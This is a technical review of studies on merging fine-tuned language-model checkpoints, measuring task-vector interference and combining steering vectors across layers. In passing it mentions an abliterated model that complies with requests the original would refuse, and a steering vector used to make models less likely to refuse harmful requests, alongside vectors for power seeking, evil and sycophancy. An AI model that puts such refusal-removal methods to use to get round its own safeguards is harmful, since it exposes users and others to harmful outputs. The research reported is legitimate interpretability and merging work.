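An average over 16 general benchmarks is a poor measure of whether a merge preserved what each checkpoint was made to do. None of the benchmarks tests whether the smart-home assistant can still control a home or whether the abliterated model still complies with requests that the original model would refuse. The average can also hide large changes on individual benchmarks. Merging all 12 checkpoints of Llama 3.2 3B with Iso-C gave the largest gain on any single benchmark, 13% on PROST, a test of physical reasoning, but lowered the average by 2.5 points.

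Hitit and colleagues ran one experiment closer to this question, using three mathematics checkpoints and three medical ones for each Qwen3 base model. A merge of all six did about as well on mathematics as a merge of the three mathematics models, and about as well on medicine as a merge of the three medical ones. This is evidence that the two groups don't interfere much, though interference is easier to avoid when the groups handle different inputs, as they do here. Comparing one merge with another also doesn't show how much of a single specialist's skill either kept.

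In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They merged each base model's eight checkpoints with five methods and compared the merged models on every task with the checkpoint trained for that task. These are the accuracies, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B with plain averaging.

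| Task | Own checkpoint | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 90.8 | 86.1 |
| Whether two news sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) | 88.0 | 74.0 |
| Whether two questions are duplicates (QQP) | 88.0 | 63.2 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WNLI) | 78.9 | 19.7 |

The merged model kept nearly all of one skill but lost others almost completely. The 19.7% score on WNLI, a yes-or-no task, is far worse than guessing. On the duplicate-question task, all five methods scored exactly 63.2%, which suggests that the merged models gave the same answer to nearly every pair.

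Performance depended far more on the task than on the merging method. In an analysis of variance, the effect of the task was highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶), while the effect of the method was not significant (p = 0.575). Cao and colleagues also merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B. In two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its score, and only one group kept every task's loss within 10%.

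They then merged pairs of Qwen2.5-3B checkpoints and checked whether conflict between the weight changes predicted the loss. Neither cosine similarity nor the share of opposite signs correlated significantly with the loss, though 28 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Distances between the models' internal activations predicted the loss better.

### Predicting merge collapse

Cao and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that a merged model loses a skill that one of its checkpoints had. In a more severe kind, the merged model performs far worse than the base model that all its checkpoints started from. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) studied this severe kind in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* and looked for a way to predict it from the weights alone.

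Their main example merges the mathematics and coding specialists of Qwen2.5-7B. They scaled the two task vectors to equal length, averaged them and halved the result, so that each specialist contributed about a quarter of its change. Although they merged only the feed-forward weights, average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 68.0% for the base model to 49.5%. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 82.8% to 22.0%, although each specialist alone scored above 80%. When they applied the average without halving it, the model solved none of these problems in free generation, and its perplexity rose from 8.6 to about 460,000.

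Lee and colleagues' predictor starts from the variance of the specialists' changes at each weight. If one specialist changes a weight by +3 and the other by −1, the mean is 1, the mean square is 5 and the variance is 5 − 1² = 4. If both change it by the same amount, the variance is zero. They call this variance "interference", but it measures how much the specialists' weight changes differ, not how far the outputs depart from additivity.

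To get from variance to expected damage, they assume that each specialist's change is a shared signal plus independent noise with variance v. Averaging K specialists reduces the noise variance to v/K, and multiplying the average by a coefficient c multiplies its standard deviation by c. Using the measured variance I, averaged over the weights, in place of the unknown v gives the interference score:

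score = c√(I/K).

Lee and colleagues computed this for 22 merges from four model families. Seven were destructive, meaning that perplexity exceeded 100 or average accuracy fell more than 10 points below the base. The other 15 had an average accuracy no more than about a point below the base. The table shows six of the merges, with scores in thousandths and accuracies in percent. PRISM is their repair method.

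| Merge | Score | Base | Average | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Japanese + biomedical | 5.19 | 56.1 | 35.8 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math + Coder | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math + Finance | 0.65 | 68.1 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B, maths + chat | 0.23 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Coder + Coder-Instruct | 0.19 | 68.1 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R1-Distill + Tulu-3 | 0.09 | 59.3 | 62.6 | 59.6 |

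They set the score's threshold at 1.9 using nine merges, then kept it fixed and predicted the outcomes of 14 more before evaluating them. Twelve predictions were correct, whereas predicting "harmless" every time would have got nine right. All three merges they predicted would collapse did, and both errors were collapses they had predicted would be harmless.

The evidence is narrower than these counts suggest. Every public merge above the threshold includes a Qwen2.5 Coder model, and all 28 screened public pairs without a coding specialist scored below half the threshold. A score that only detected this heavily trained family would have flagged the same public merges.

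The Japanese and biomedical pair is stronger evidence because Lee and colleagues trained both models themselves, starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training. After a billion tokens each, the merge was harmless, at 55.4% against the base model's 56.1%. After about another billion at five times the learning rate, each model had improved in its own domain, but their merge collapsed, as predicted. However, more training also makes the task vectors longer, so this experiment can't show whether disagreement or length caused the collapse.

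Other results in the paper suggest that the size of the changes is a better predictor than their variance. When Lee and colleagues replaced the variance in the score with the mean square, which measures total size, it separated all 22 merges without error. They made this comparison after the outcomes were known, so it needs testing on new merges. The merge of Coder with Coder-Instruct shows why size would work better. The two specialists' changes are so similar that their variance is low and the merged model's feed-forward weights lie roughly halfway between the base and Coder. Its attention weights are the base's. The merged model still collapsed, probably because one large change was applied at half strength to part of the network, with little conflict between two skills. Conversely, adding the much less altered Instruct model to the merge of Math and Coder made it harmless, probably because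 the scaling step shrank all three task vectors to the length of the shortest.

Disagreement in sign, which TIES is designed to resolve, was often highest in harmless merges and lowest in some of the worst collapses. Nevertheless, TIES scored 61.1% on the Math and Coder merge, compared with 49.5% for the plain average, though it was still well below the base.

### How far the repair helps

PRISM averages the task vectors and then applies soft thresholding, which shrinks every averaged weight change by a threshold and sets any change smaller than the threshold to zero. The threshold for each layer is √(2I log n), where I is the layer's mean variance and n is its number of weights. For layers of this size, that is about six times the square root of I, which would remove nearly everything, so PRISM keeps at least 0.1% of the weight changes in each matrix. In the Math and Coder merge, this minimum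 determined how many changes were kept in every layer. Doubling or tripling the calibrated threshold gave an identical model, so the variance had no influence on which changes PRISM kept.

PRISM brought the scores of all five collapsed merges that were above the threshold back to within about half a point of the base. It did this mostly by undoing the merge. In the Math and Coder case, the final change is only 2.2% as long as the plain average. When Lee and colleagues uniformly shrank the plain average to the same length, it scored 68.1%, compared with 67.8% for PRISM and 68.0% for the base.

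The PRISM merge mostly failed to recover the specialists' skills. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the mathematics specialist scored 53.6%, the base 38.2% and the merge 30.2%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the coding specialist scored 59.8%, the base 56.7% and the merge 51.2%. In a second HumanEval evaluation with different prompts, the merge scored 65.9%, compared with 62.2% for the uniformly shrunken average and 62.8% for the base, a lead over the base of about five problems out of 164.

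PRISM can also remove real gains. Plain averaging of R1-Distill and Tulu-3 in Llama-3.1-8B improved accuracy by 3.3 points over the base, and PRISM reduced the improvement to 0.3. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using PRISM only when the score is above the threshold. This leaves the two collapses below the threshold unrepaired, but PRISM would not have helped them anyway, because it turns off its thresholding when opposite signs account for little of the variance.

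## Measuring the interaction between two task vectors

A merged model can fail because its task vectors interfere, or because their separate effects make a bad model even when they add exactly. Benchmark scores don't distinguish between these cases. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) therefore measured interference directly, by comparing a merged model's next-token probabilities with those it would give if the two effects added up.

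Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained LoRA adapters on four datasets (school mathematics, code, general instructions and safe responses) and repeated the training with three random seeds. The adapters' names describe only the training data, since they didn't test whether the safety adapter made the model safer. They rescaled all the task vectors to the same length before combining them, because a short vector could look more additive just by changing the model less.

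### The interaction ratio

Call the two task vectors A and B. The measurement has five steps:

1. Choose a coefficient for each vector from 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.2. This gives a 7 by 7 grid of models. The model with both coefficients at 1 is the plain sum.
2. Give every model the same prompt and record its logits for the first token of the answer.
3. For each of the 36 models that contain both vectors, predict the logits under additivity. The prediction is the logits with A alone, plus the logits with B alone, minus the logits of the base model.
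4. Convert the prediction into probabilities and measure how far they are from the merged model's actual probabilities.
5. Divide by how far the merged model's probabilities are from the base model's.

Because logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, adding them means multiplying probabilities. The predicted probability of each token is therefore

p_add ∝ p_A · p_B / p_0,

where p_A and p_B are its probabilities with each vector alone and p_0 is its probability in the base model. The prediction uses each vector's measured effect at the same coefficient as in the sum. A vector whose effect is not proportional to its coefficient therefore doesn't count as interfering with anything.

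Steps 4 and 5 use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their midpoint. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 0.69 when they have no token in common. Zhu and colleagues average the two divergences separately over 60 prompts and the 36 models, then divide one average by the other to get the interaction ratio. A ratio of 0 means that the effects of the two task vectors add exactly on the logit scale.

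In an example with only two possible tokens, the base model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and each vector alone raises the first token to 0.8. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28 for the first token and 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.08 for the second. Dividing by their total gives a prediction of 0.94 and 0.06. If the merged model gives 0.80 and 0.20, the second vector has added nothing. The merged model's divergence is then 0.023 from the prediction and 0.051 from the base, so the interaction ratio is 46%. The ratio would be 9% if the merged model gave the first token 0.87, and 3% if it gave 0.90.

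The ratio rises whether the merged model falls short of the prediction or overshoots it, so it doesn't show whether two vectors weaken or strengthen each other.

### Interference depends on the prompt

The main comparison is between two merged pairs, code with mathematics and code with safety. Both contain the same code vector, so any difference comes from the other vector. The table gives the interaction ratios for Qwen2.5-1.5B in percent and the difference in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

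| Prompts | Code + mathematics | Code + safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.53 | 8.49 | 5.96 (4.14 to 7.93) |
| Instructions | 1.74 | 9.31 | 7.58 (5.59 to 9.69) |
| Safety | 4.24 | 6.20 | 1.97 (−0.03 to 4.14) |
| Mathematics | 2.88 | 2.98 | 0.10 (−0.83 to 0.91) |

The same two merged models differ clearly on code and instruction prompts but not on mathematics prompts. Interference between two task vectors therefore depends on the prompts, so anyone claiming that two vectors combine well has to specify which prompts they used.

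The result for mathematics needs care, because a ratio can stay the same while both of its parts grow. On mathematics prompts, the merge with safety is 2.4 times as far from its additive prediction as the merge with mathematics, but it has also moved 2.3 times as far from the base model, so the ratio hardly changes. On code prompts, the gap from the prediction is 4.7 times as large, while the distance from the base is only 1.4 times as large. The choice of the first token also matters. Zhu and colleagues found a difference of 1.9 points (0.9 to 2.9) when they measured the interaction over whole reference answers to public mathematics problems.

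The results for code and instruction prompts held in every other model tested. In Qwen2.5-7B the differences were larger, at 9.5 points on code prompts and 10.6 on instruction prompts, and a difference of 2.0 points (0.6 to 3.2) appeared on mathematics prompts. These larger differences count against the explanation that the vectors interfere because a small network lacks room for both skills, which would predict less interference in the larger model. In Llama-3.1-8B the differences were 4.9 and 5.3 points. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 4.4 and 3.0 points, so the effect doesn't come from the low rank of LoRA adapters. The intervals excluded zero in all these cases, and the differences had the same sign across all three seeds.

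### Predictions for unseen pairs

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether they could predict interference involving tasks they hadn't trained on. Before training adapters for summarization and English-to-French translation, they recorded their prediction that either task would interfere strongly with safety or instructions, moderately with code and weakly with mathematics. That gives four pairs with high expected interference and two with low, for eight comparisons. They set the threshold for success at six of the eight.

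All eight comparisons came out as predicted when Zhu and colleagues averaged the ratio over six types of prompt. The four high pairs had average ratios of 9.4% to 16.6%, and the two low pairs had 6.1% and 8.5%. The comparisons are not independent because the pairs share adapters, so Zhu and colleagues used a test that reassigns the expectations among the four original tasks. Only 12 reassignments are possible, so even a perfect result can't give a p-value below 1/12, or 0.083. The three training seeds show only that the direction is consistent, because all three would agree by chance 1 time in 8.

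The average also hides how much the results depend on the type of prompt. The predictions were right in all eight comparisons for each of instruction, safety and summarization prompts, and in six for translation prompts. They were right in only four for code prompts and three for mathematics prompts, no better than guessing. Summarization prompts strongly affect the average because their ratios are high. For example, the merge of safety and translation had a ratio of 38.7% on summarization prompts and 3.8% on mathematics prompts. The middle category was also less reliable, since high pairs exceeded middle pairs in only five of eight comparisons.

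### What counts as a large ratio

Zhu and colleagues combined their code vectors with two other kinds of vector to give the ratio a reference scale. The first was a random vector of the same length, which gave ratios of only 0.1% to 0.5%. This is a natural low baseline, but a random vector probably changes the output very little by itself, so the code vectors have little to interact with.

The code vector was also paired with another code vector, trained with a different random seed. They expected this pair's ratio to be near the floor, but it averaged 9.3% on code prompts, slightly higher than the ratio for code and safety. Adding two vectors for the same task pushes the model about twice as far toward the same behaviour, but the effect may not grow as fast as the additive prediction assumes, so similar vectors can interfere a great deal without conflicting.

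Zhu and colleagues conclude that interference is greater when the tasks are more related. They report 0.4% for the case labeled "unrelated", 2.5% for code with mathematics, 8.5% for code with safety, and 9.3% for the same task twice. The evidence for this ordering is weak. They describe no unrelated pair of tasks, and the 0.4% appears to be the result for random directions. They also offer no independent measure by which code is more related to safety than to mathematics, and their own measures of dataset similarity failed to predict interference in new pairs.

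### The effect of the prompt's format

The most surprising result came from changing the format of the prompts while keeping their content. Zhu and colleagues took 60 programming problems from public benchmarks and presented each one as plain text, in the Alpaca instruction template used to train the adapters, and in ChatML, the Qwen chat template, which the adapters had not been trained on. The table gives the difference between the two pairs, code with safety minus code with mathematics, in percentage points.

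| Format | Difference in interaction ratio |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 6.91 (3.71 to 10.87) |
| Training template | 0.34 (−0.16 to 0.86) |
| Untrained chat template | 12.51 (7.70 to 20.87) |

The training template removed almost all of the difference. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that the chat template would do the same, but with that template the difference remained and may have grown.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) looked for the cause. It is the companion study that *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* cites for its explanation. The two papers share a first author, Chencheng Zhu, and use the same training and measurement protocol, so the companion study is not an independent replication.

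It found that the training template mainly increases the ratio's denominator, which is the merged model's divergence from the base. The adapters learned to respond after this template, so they change the output much more when it is present. The divergence from the base rose about thirteenfold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the divergence from the additive prediction stayed the same or grew. For example, a divergence of 0.002 from the prediction is 8% of 0.025 but 0.6% of 0.32. Two other instruction templates had a similar effect. A prefix of the same length with no instruction increased the numerator and denominator together, as did ChatML.

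In the training template, the intended changes become so large that the same interaction matters less in comparison. This is a more accurate description than Zhu and colleagues', which is that the template hides interference. If users will always send prompts in the training template, a low ratio there is reassuring. But it is weak evidence about other formats, which a merged model may well encounter, particularly if its parts come from developers who used different templates. A developer should therefore test a merge in the formats and on the kinds of prompt that it will receive. Zhu and colleagues recommend plain prompts from those kinds of input. They also recommend comparing each merge with a second pair that shares one of its task vectors, since an absolute ratio is hard to interpret.

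A reassuring result for a pair may not hold for larger merges. With the training template and every coefficient at 1, Zhu found a ratio of 0.3% for two adapters, 20% for four and 82% for six.

Results on standard coding benchmarks were inconclusive about interference. Zhu and colleagues had the merged models write programs and counted how many passed their tests at the first attempt. For the solve rates S, the interaction is S_AB − S_A − S_B + S_0, which has the same form as the formula for logits. The size of this interaction differed between the two pairs by 4.1 points on HumanEval+ (interval −2.4 to 12.6) and by −0.15 points on MBPP+, another set of programming problems (−2.65 to 2.38). They interpret this as the benchmarks failing to detect interference. But the interval for HumanEval+ includes both no effect and a substantial one, so this result doesn't show that the benchmark missed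 anything.

### Where the interaction arises in the network

The companion study also followed the interaction through the layers. At any layer, the additive prediction for the residual stream is the stream with A alone, plus the stream with B alone, minus the base model's stream. The interaction term is whatever the merged model's stream contains beyond that:

I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_0.

Subtracting the interaction term I from the merged model's stream gives the state that exact additivity would produce at that layer. Zhu did this at several depths for the merge of code and safety. After removal at layer 8 of 28, the term grew back to 99% of its original size by the end of the network, in almost the same direction, because the later layers still contain both adapters and generate the interaction again. Removal had a lasting effect on the output only in late layers. Averaged over five depths,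 removal reduced the interaction ratio by about 19% of its value.

The direction of the correction mattered more than its size. Changes of the same size in random directions, or in the direction of the interaction for a different prompt, increased the ratio. Even removing the correct interaction did not make the merged model consistently more likely to produce the continuation that the specialist had written. Reducing the measured interaction therefore did not reliably improve behaviour, at least in these merges of two adapters, which had done little harm to begin with.

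### Interference and merge collapse

To test whether the interaction ratio can predict merge collapse, Zhu needed a merge that failed badly. Adding six adapters to Qwen2.5-1.5B with coefficients of 1.5 reduced the average score on a set of coding tasks to 0.42, compared with 0.91 for the code adapter alone. The base model scored 0.96, so these tasks can reveal a collapse but not whether the code adapter's skill survived.

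Zhu used four methods to combine the same six adapters, including TIES and a method that applied only TIES's trimming step. The last column of the table gives the average distance between the merged model's activations and those of the specialists.

| Method | Coding score | Interaction ratio | Distance from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
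| Plain sum | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

The interaction ratio did not help in choosing a method, whether each method had its own prediction or all four shared one. With separate predictions, TIES had the highest ratio but preserved the most skill. Its ratio was high partly because of the prediction used for it. When Zhu used one shared prediction, the four methods' ratios differed by at most 0.015 within any seed, while their coding scores differed by 0.6 to 0.9.

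The ratio failed less completely in Qwen2.5-7B, where Zhu merged three adapters and tested them on GSM8K and HumanEval. It ranked the methods correctly in seven of nine settings, though it barely varied in the most damaged one. Distance from the specialists' activations ranked the methods correctly in that setting and almost perfectly in the smaller model. With only four methods, this is modest evidence for the alternative measure. The measure may also work mainly by reflecting how far each method moves the model, since TIES and trimming both discard most of each task vector.

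In the more important experiment, Zhu tested whether the interaction causes the collapse. Zhu removed the interaction term from the six-adapter merge at every text position in late layers while the model wrote its answers, which forced the late activations to follow the additive prediction. Coding scores were between 0.25 and 0.39 across the three seeds, and in two of them the model did worse than before the removal. The model was therefore still broken when the six adapters' separate effects were added with almost no interaction. A similar but less thorough removal in the 7B model recovered at most 4% of the lost performance.

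Smaller coefficients restored performance, which suggests that the drop came mainly from the total size of the added changes. Functional additivity is therefore not enough to ensure that many vectors can be combined without losing performance.

Zhu calls the interaction a "bystander" in the collapse, but one result doesn't fit. Removing a quarter of the interaction at each step raised the coding score in all three seeds, by 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01. It also made the model worse at predicting the specialist's own answers, and Zhu has no explanation for why both happened. Partial removal may help in some cases, even though full removal did not repair the collapse.

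### Why angles between task vectors predict so little

The cosine similarity of two task vectors is the same for every prompt, so at best it could predict their average interference over a set of prompts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the interaction ratio for the code and safety vectors ranged from 3.0% on mathematics prompts to 9.3% on instruction prompts.

Even that prediction was poor in the companion study, where cosine similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with measured interference across nine held-out pairs. The size of the interaction term in the activations did better, at about 0.64, but nine pairs are too few to establish that the difference is real. Zhu and colleagues also looked for clusters among the task vectors of Qwen2.5-0.5B and found that vectors for the same task were not detectably closer to each other than vectors for different tasks. Even so, on code prompts, code interfered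 6.2 points more with safety than with mathematics.

In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlapping directions caused the interference by comparing two ways of merging adapters. They trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on separate categories of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and merged them in groups of two or three. One method averaged the weight changes. The other scaled every weight change to length 1, averaged the directions and then restored a typical length. They expected the second method to do better if overlap was the cause, because it treated direction separately from length. For pairs of adapters, both methods scored 0.53% in Llama, and 1.24% and 1.23% in Mistral.

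Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that angles in weight space don't determine interference. Their experiment only weakly supports this, because both methods scored close to zero and comparing them can't show whether handling directions differently would help a merge that works. In a separate test on three categories, single adapters raised Llama's accuracy from 0.7% to 12.4%, so the merged adapters seem to have lost nearly all of that gain.

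The two methods are also more alike than they look, because they merge two adapters of equal length into the same direction, whatever the angle between them. Only the length of the result differs, by about a third when the cosine is 0.15. This is a simpler explanation for the tie than the one Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues give, which is that the adapters point in nearly the same direction. The average cosine similarity they measured was only about 0.15 in Llama and 0.10 in Mistral, which is close to a right angle.

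Measures that use data, including the distances between internal activations that Cao and colleagues tested in language models, have had more success. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, looked for predictors of merging success in image classifiers. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 tasks, merged the 190 possible pairs with five methods, and calculated 28 measures for each pair before merging. No single measure was sufficient. Weighted combinations correlated with the merged models' accuracy at 0.45 to 0.70, so they explained at most about half of the variation. The useful measures differed between merging methods, and some had opposite effects in different methods.

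Comparisons of the two models' gradients, calculated from ten examples per task, were the most consistent predictors. This fits the linear approximation used to explain weight disentanglement, in which a task vector's effect on an input depends on the gradient for that input. The angle between two task vectors doesn't include this information about the input. But each image in these experiments belongs to one task, so the correlations may not hold for language-model adapters that act on the same prompts.

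## One summed steering vector or one vector per layer

A task vector usually changes weights throughout the network, whereas a steering vector is added to the residual stream at a layer the developer picks. With two steering vectors, the developer can add their sum at a single layer or add each one at a different layer. Several later papers favour separate layers, citing one experiment from 2024. Newer results are more mixed, and the strength of each vector and the choice of layer may explain much of the difference.

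### What separate layers change

Suppose a developer adds vector a at layer 11 and vector b at layer 15, with coefficients α and β. At layer 15, the residual stream still contains a, along with whatever layers 12 to 15 have added in response to it. If R(αa) is that response and h is the unsteered stream at layer 15, the two options give:

- separate layers: h + αa + R(αa) + βb
- one sum at layer 15: h + αa + βb

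If a is the same vector in both cases, the cases differ only in the response R(αa). In practice, a differs too, because developers usually extract each vector from the layer where they will add it. In both cases, the network processes the two vectors together from layer 16 onward, so normalization can still make each weaken the other even when they are added at separate layers.

Adding a and b at separate layers changes the stream that b enters. The developer extracted b and chose its coefficient in a model without a, but adds b to a stream that a has already altered. Suppose b has length 1, β is 4, and R(αa) includes 3 units in b's direction. The total push along b is then 7 instead of 4, even if a and b are orthogonal. With −3 units, it would be only 1. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) points out that the same problem affects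 trained gates that set the strength of each vector.

This effect is mostly one-way. Vector b is added after layers 12 to 15 have run, so it can't change how they respond to a at the same token. It can influence those layers at later tokens, but only by changing the text the model generates.

The main advantage of giving each vector its own layer is that each can act at the depth where it works best. A summed vector puts them all in one layer, where their lengths may also be badly matched. Ghasemi and colleagues found that which trait has the longest vector depends on the layer, so a plain sum can favour different traits at different layers.

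### The experiment from March 2024

The experiment that later papers cite is by van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and five behaviours: myopia (a preference for immediate rewards), wealth seeking, agreeableness, anti-immigration views and political sycophancy. For each behaviour, they made a CAA vector from 500 two-choice questions and tested it on about 300 others. Their matching score is the share of answers that show the behaviour. Each option is the matching answer about half the time, so a model that always picks the same option scores about 0.5.

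They first combined all five vectors at layer 15 in eight ways, taking the sum or the mean, with or without a tuned coefficient for each vector, and adding or subtracting the result. Only myopia moved substantially in the intended direction. No combination substantially changed wealth seeking, and anti-immigration scores generally moved the wrong way. Some combinations made the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

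They then injected the five vectors at layers 11 to 15, one per layer, and varied a shared coefficient from −2 to 2. Myopia and wealth seeking changed about as much as when steered alone. The effects on agreeableness and anti-immigration views were weaker and less reliable, and small coefficients moved agreeableness in the wrong direction. Sycophancy did not change, but its vector had hardly worked alone either. With coefficients of −1 and 1, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points.

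Van der Weij and colleagues had expected interactions between layers to weaken steering, and they concluded that these interactions do less harm than merging the vectors. However, the two methods also differed in strength. The separate vectors were tested at 81 values of their shared coefficient, so they had many chances to reach a good setting, while each sum or mean was tested at one fixed strength. Taking the mean of five vectors also reduces each to a fifth of its strength.

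For subtraction at layer 15, the weighted sum used tuned coefficients of 5 for sycophancy, 2 for wealth seeking, 1 each for myopia and agreeableness, and 0.5 for anti-immigration views. If the original vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the sycophancy vector would account for 80% of the sum's squared length, although it had almost no effect alone. This may be why subtracting the weighted sum raised the myopia score above that of the unsteered model. A fairer comparison would leave out the sycophancy vector and vary the strength of the sum over the same range. The test also scored only one-token answers, so it can't show whether longer text would have stayed coherent.

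### Small tests with better results

Three other papers reported more success with combinations. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) injected pairs of vectors into Phi-3, each at its own best layer, and the model followed both instructions, such as those on format and length, better. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) steered Mistral 7B toward another language and a second property, such as informality, at every attention head in every layer, and achieved both with little increase in perplexity. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summed pairs of trained vectors at one layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, and each behaviour scored higher with the pair than with its own vector alone.

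The last result shows that a sum at one layer can work. On a scale from 1 to 4, wealth seeking rose from 1.46 in the unsteered model to 1.89 with its own vector and 2.30 with the power-seeking vector added. The paper doesn't report how much the power-seeking vector raises wealth seeking by itself. If that increase is 0.41, the effects add exactly, and if it is smaller, the vectors strengthen each other. Power and wealth are related goals, so this pair is an easier case than five unrelated behaviours.

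### A direct comparison on seven traits

In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) compared one merged vector with one vector per layer in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They steered toward either a group of four traits, including power seeking and wealth seeking, or a group of three (evil, hallucination and sycophancy). The merged vector was the average of the group's vectors. They repeated the comparison with difference-in-means vectors and with vectors trained by the method from *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*.

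A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table compares the two methods over the seven traits by the slope of this rating, which is the number of points it rises when the coefficient increases by 1.

| Model and type of vector | Traits with a higher slope for separate layers | Average slope, merged | Average slope, separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, difference in means | 5 of 7 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
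| Llama, trained | 6 of 7 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Mistral, difference in means | 4 of 7 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Mistral, trained | 2 of 7 | 0.14 | −0.06 |

Separate layers did better in 11 of 14 cases for Llama but in only 6 of 14 for Mistral. Many of the effects were small. With a slope of 0.09, the rating changes by less than 0.3 points over the full range of coefficients tested, from −1.5 to 1.5.

Steering strength also differs in this comparison. Averaging reduces each vector to a quarter of its strength in a group of four, or a third in a group of three, while the separate vectors keep their full strength. Multiplying each merged slope by the number of vectors in its group roughly corrects for this, and separate layers would then lead in 7 of the 28 cases instead of 17. This overcorrects, because a five-point rating can't keep rising in proportion to the coefficient, but it shows that the advantage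 of separate layers in Llama may come largely from stronger steering.

The choice of layer probably also matters, because a method that gives each vector its own layer has more chances to use a bad one. Wicaksana and colleagues chose each vector's layer by testing how well steering there separated answers with the trait from answers without it. For the trained hallucination vector in Mistral, they ended up with layer 2. Steering toward hallucination with separate layers then reduced it (slope −0.46), while steering with the merged vector in the middle of the network increased it (slope 0.52).

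Their own method, SYNC, chooses a new layer for each vector at every token. It had the highest slope in 21 of the 28 cases, which they attribute to keeping the vectors separate and moving them between layers as the text develops. However, SYNC also adds the average of all the vectors at every layer while the model reads the prompt, and their experiments on the group of four traits show that this merged vector accounts for most of the improvement.

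Giving each vector its own layer can also move a vector off its best layer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), a study of writing preferences, moves the second vector down one layer when two traits share a tuned layer.

### Language, conciseness and refusal in larger models

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier attempts at composition had failed because of poorly chosen layers and strengths. They tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion. One set of vectors switched the answer from English to one of nine other languages. Another vector made answers more concise, and another made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

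They scaled every vector to length 1 and tried each alone at four layers and five strengths. Language vectors worked best at early layers and conciseness vectors at middle ones. They then combined the vectors without further training, using the layers and strengths that had worked for each alone. As a baseline, they prompted the model for the same changes.

Each combination received a score for every intended change and one for relevance:

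- Language: the share of answers that a classifier assigned to the target language with more than 95% confidence.
- Conciseness: the reduction in length compared with a baseline answer. An answer 30% as long scores 0.7.
- Refusal: a rating of the answers by a safety classifier.
- Relevance: a judge model's rating of whether the answer was coherent and addressed the prompt.

The final score is the harmonic mean of these averages, which a single low value pulls down sharply. For example, the ordinary mean of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.70, but the harmonic mean is 0.54. This prevents a combination from scoring well by producing short but incoherent German text.

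Kang and colleagues average each score over all answers before taking the harmonic mean, so the result doesn't ensure that any single answer has all the intended properties. Suppose a model's answers are all relevant, but half are in German at full length and half are in English at a fifth of the length. The scores are 0.5 for language, 0.4 for conciseness and 1 for relevance. Their harmonic mean is 0.55, although no answer is both in German and concise.

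The results differed between the combinations:

- Language and refusal: the average score was above that of prompting in all four models, with the largest margin in Llama 70B. Results varied most between languages in Llama 8B.
- Language and conciseness: the average score was generally below that of prompting, and results varied more between languages in every model. Llama 8B did worst and Qwen 14B did best.
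- All three: the score was above that of prompting in all four models, but it varied more between languages than for either pair.

Kang and colleagues conclude that adding vectors can work when each is injected at its own best layer. This is useful evidence, especially for the 70B model, which is much larger than those in the earlier tests. But they didn't inject the same language and behaviour vectors as a single sum, so the experiment can't show whether separate layers made the difference. When they combined all three vectors, two shared a layer and were summed there. That combination still beat prompting, which suggests that some summing at one layer is tolerable.

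Prompting is also a stronger baseline for some combinations than for others. Kang and colleagues mention that the models often refused when the prompt asked for all three changes, so a combination that includes the refusal vector can beat prompting even if its vectors interfere substantially. A short answer in another language is an ordinary request, so prompting is much harder to beat there. This could explain why language and refusal beat the baseline while language and conciseness did not, regardless of how much the vectors interfered.

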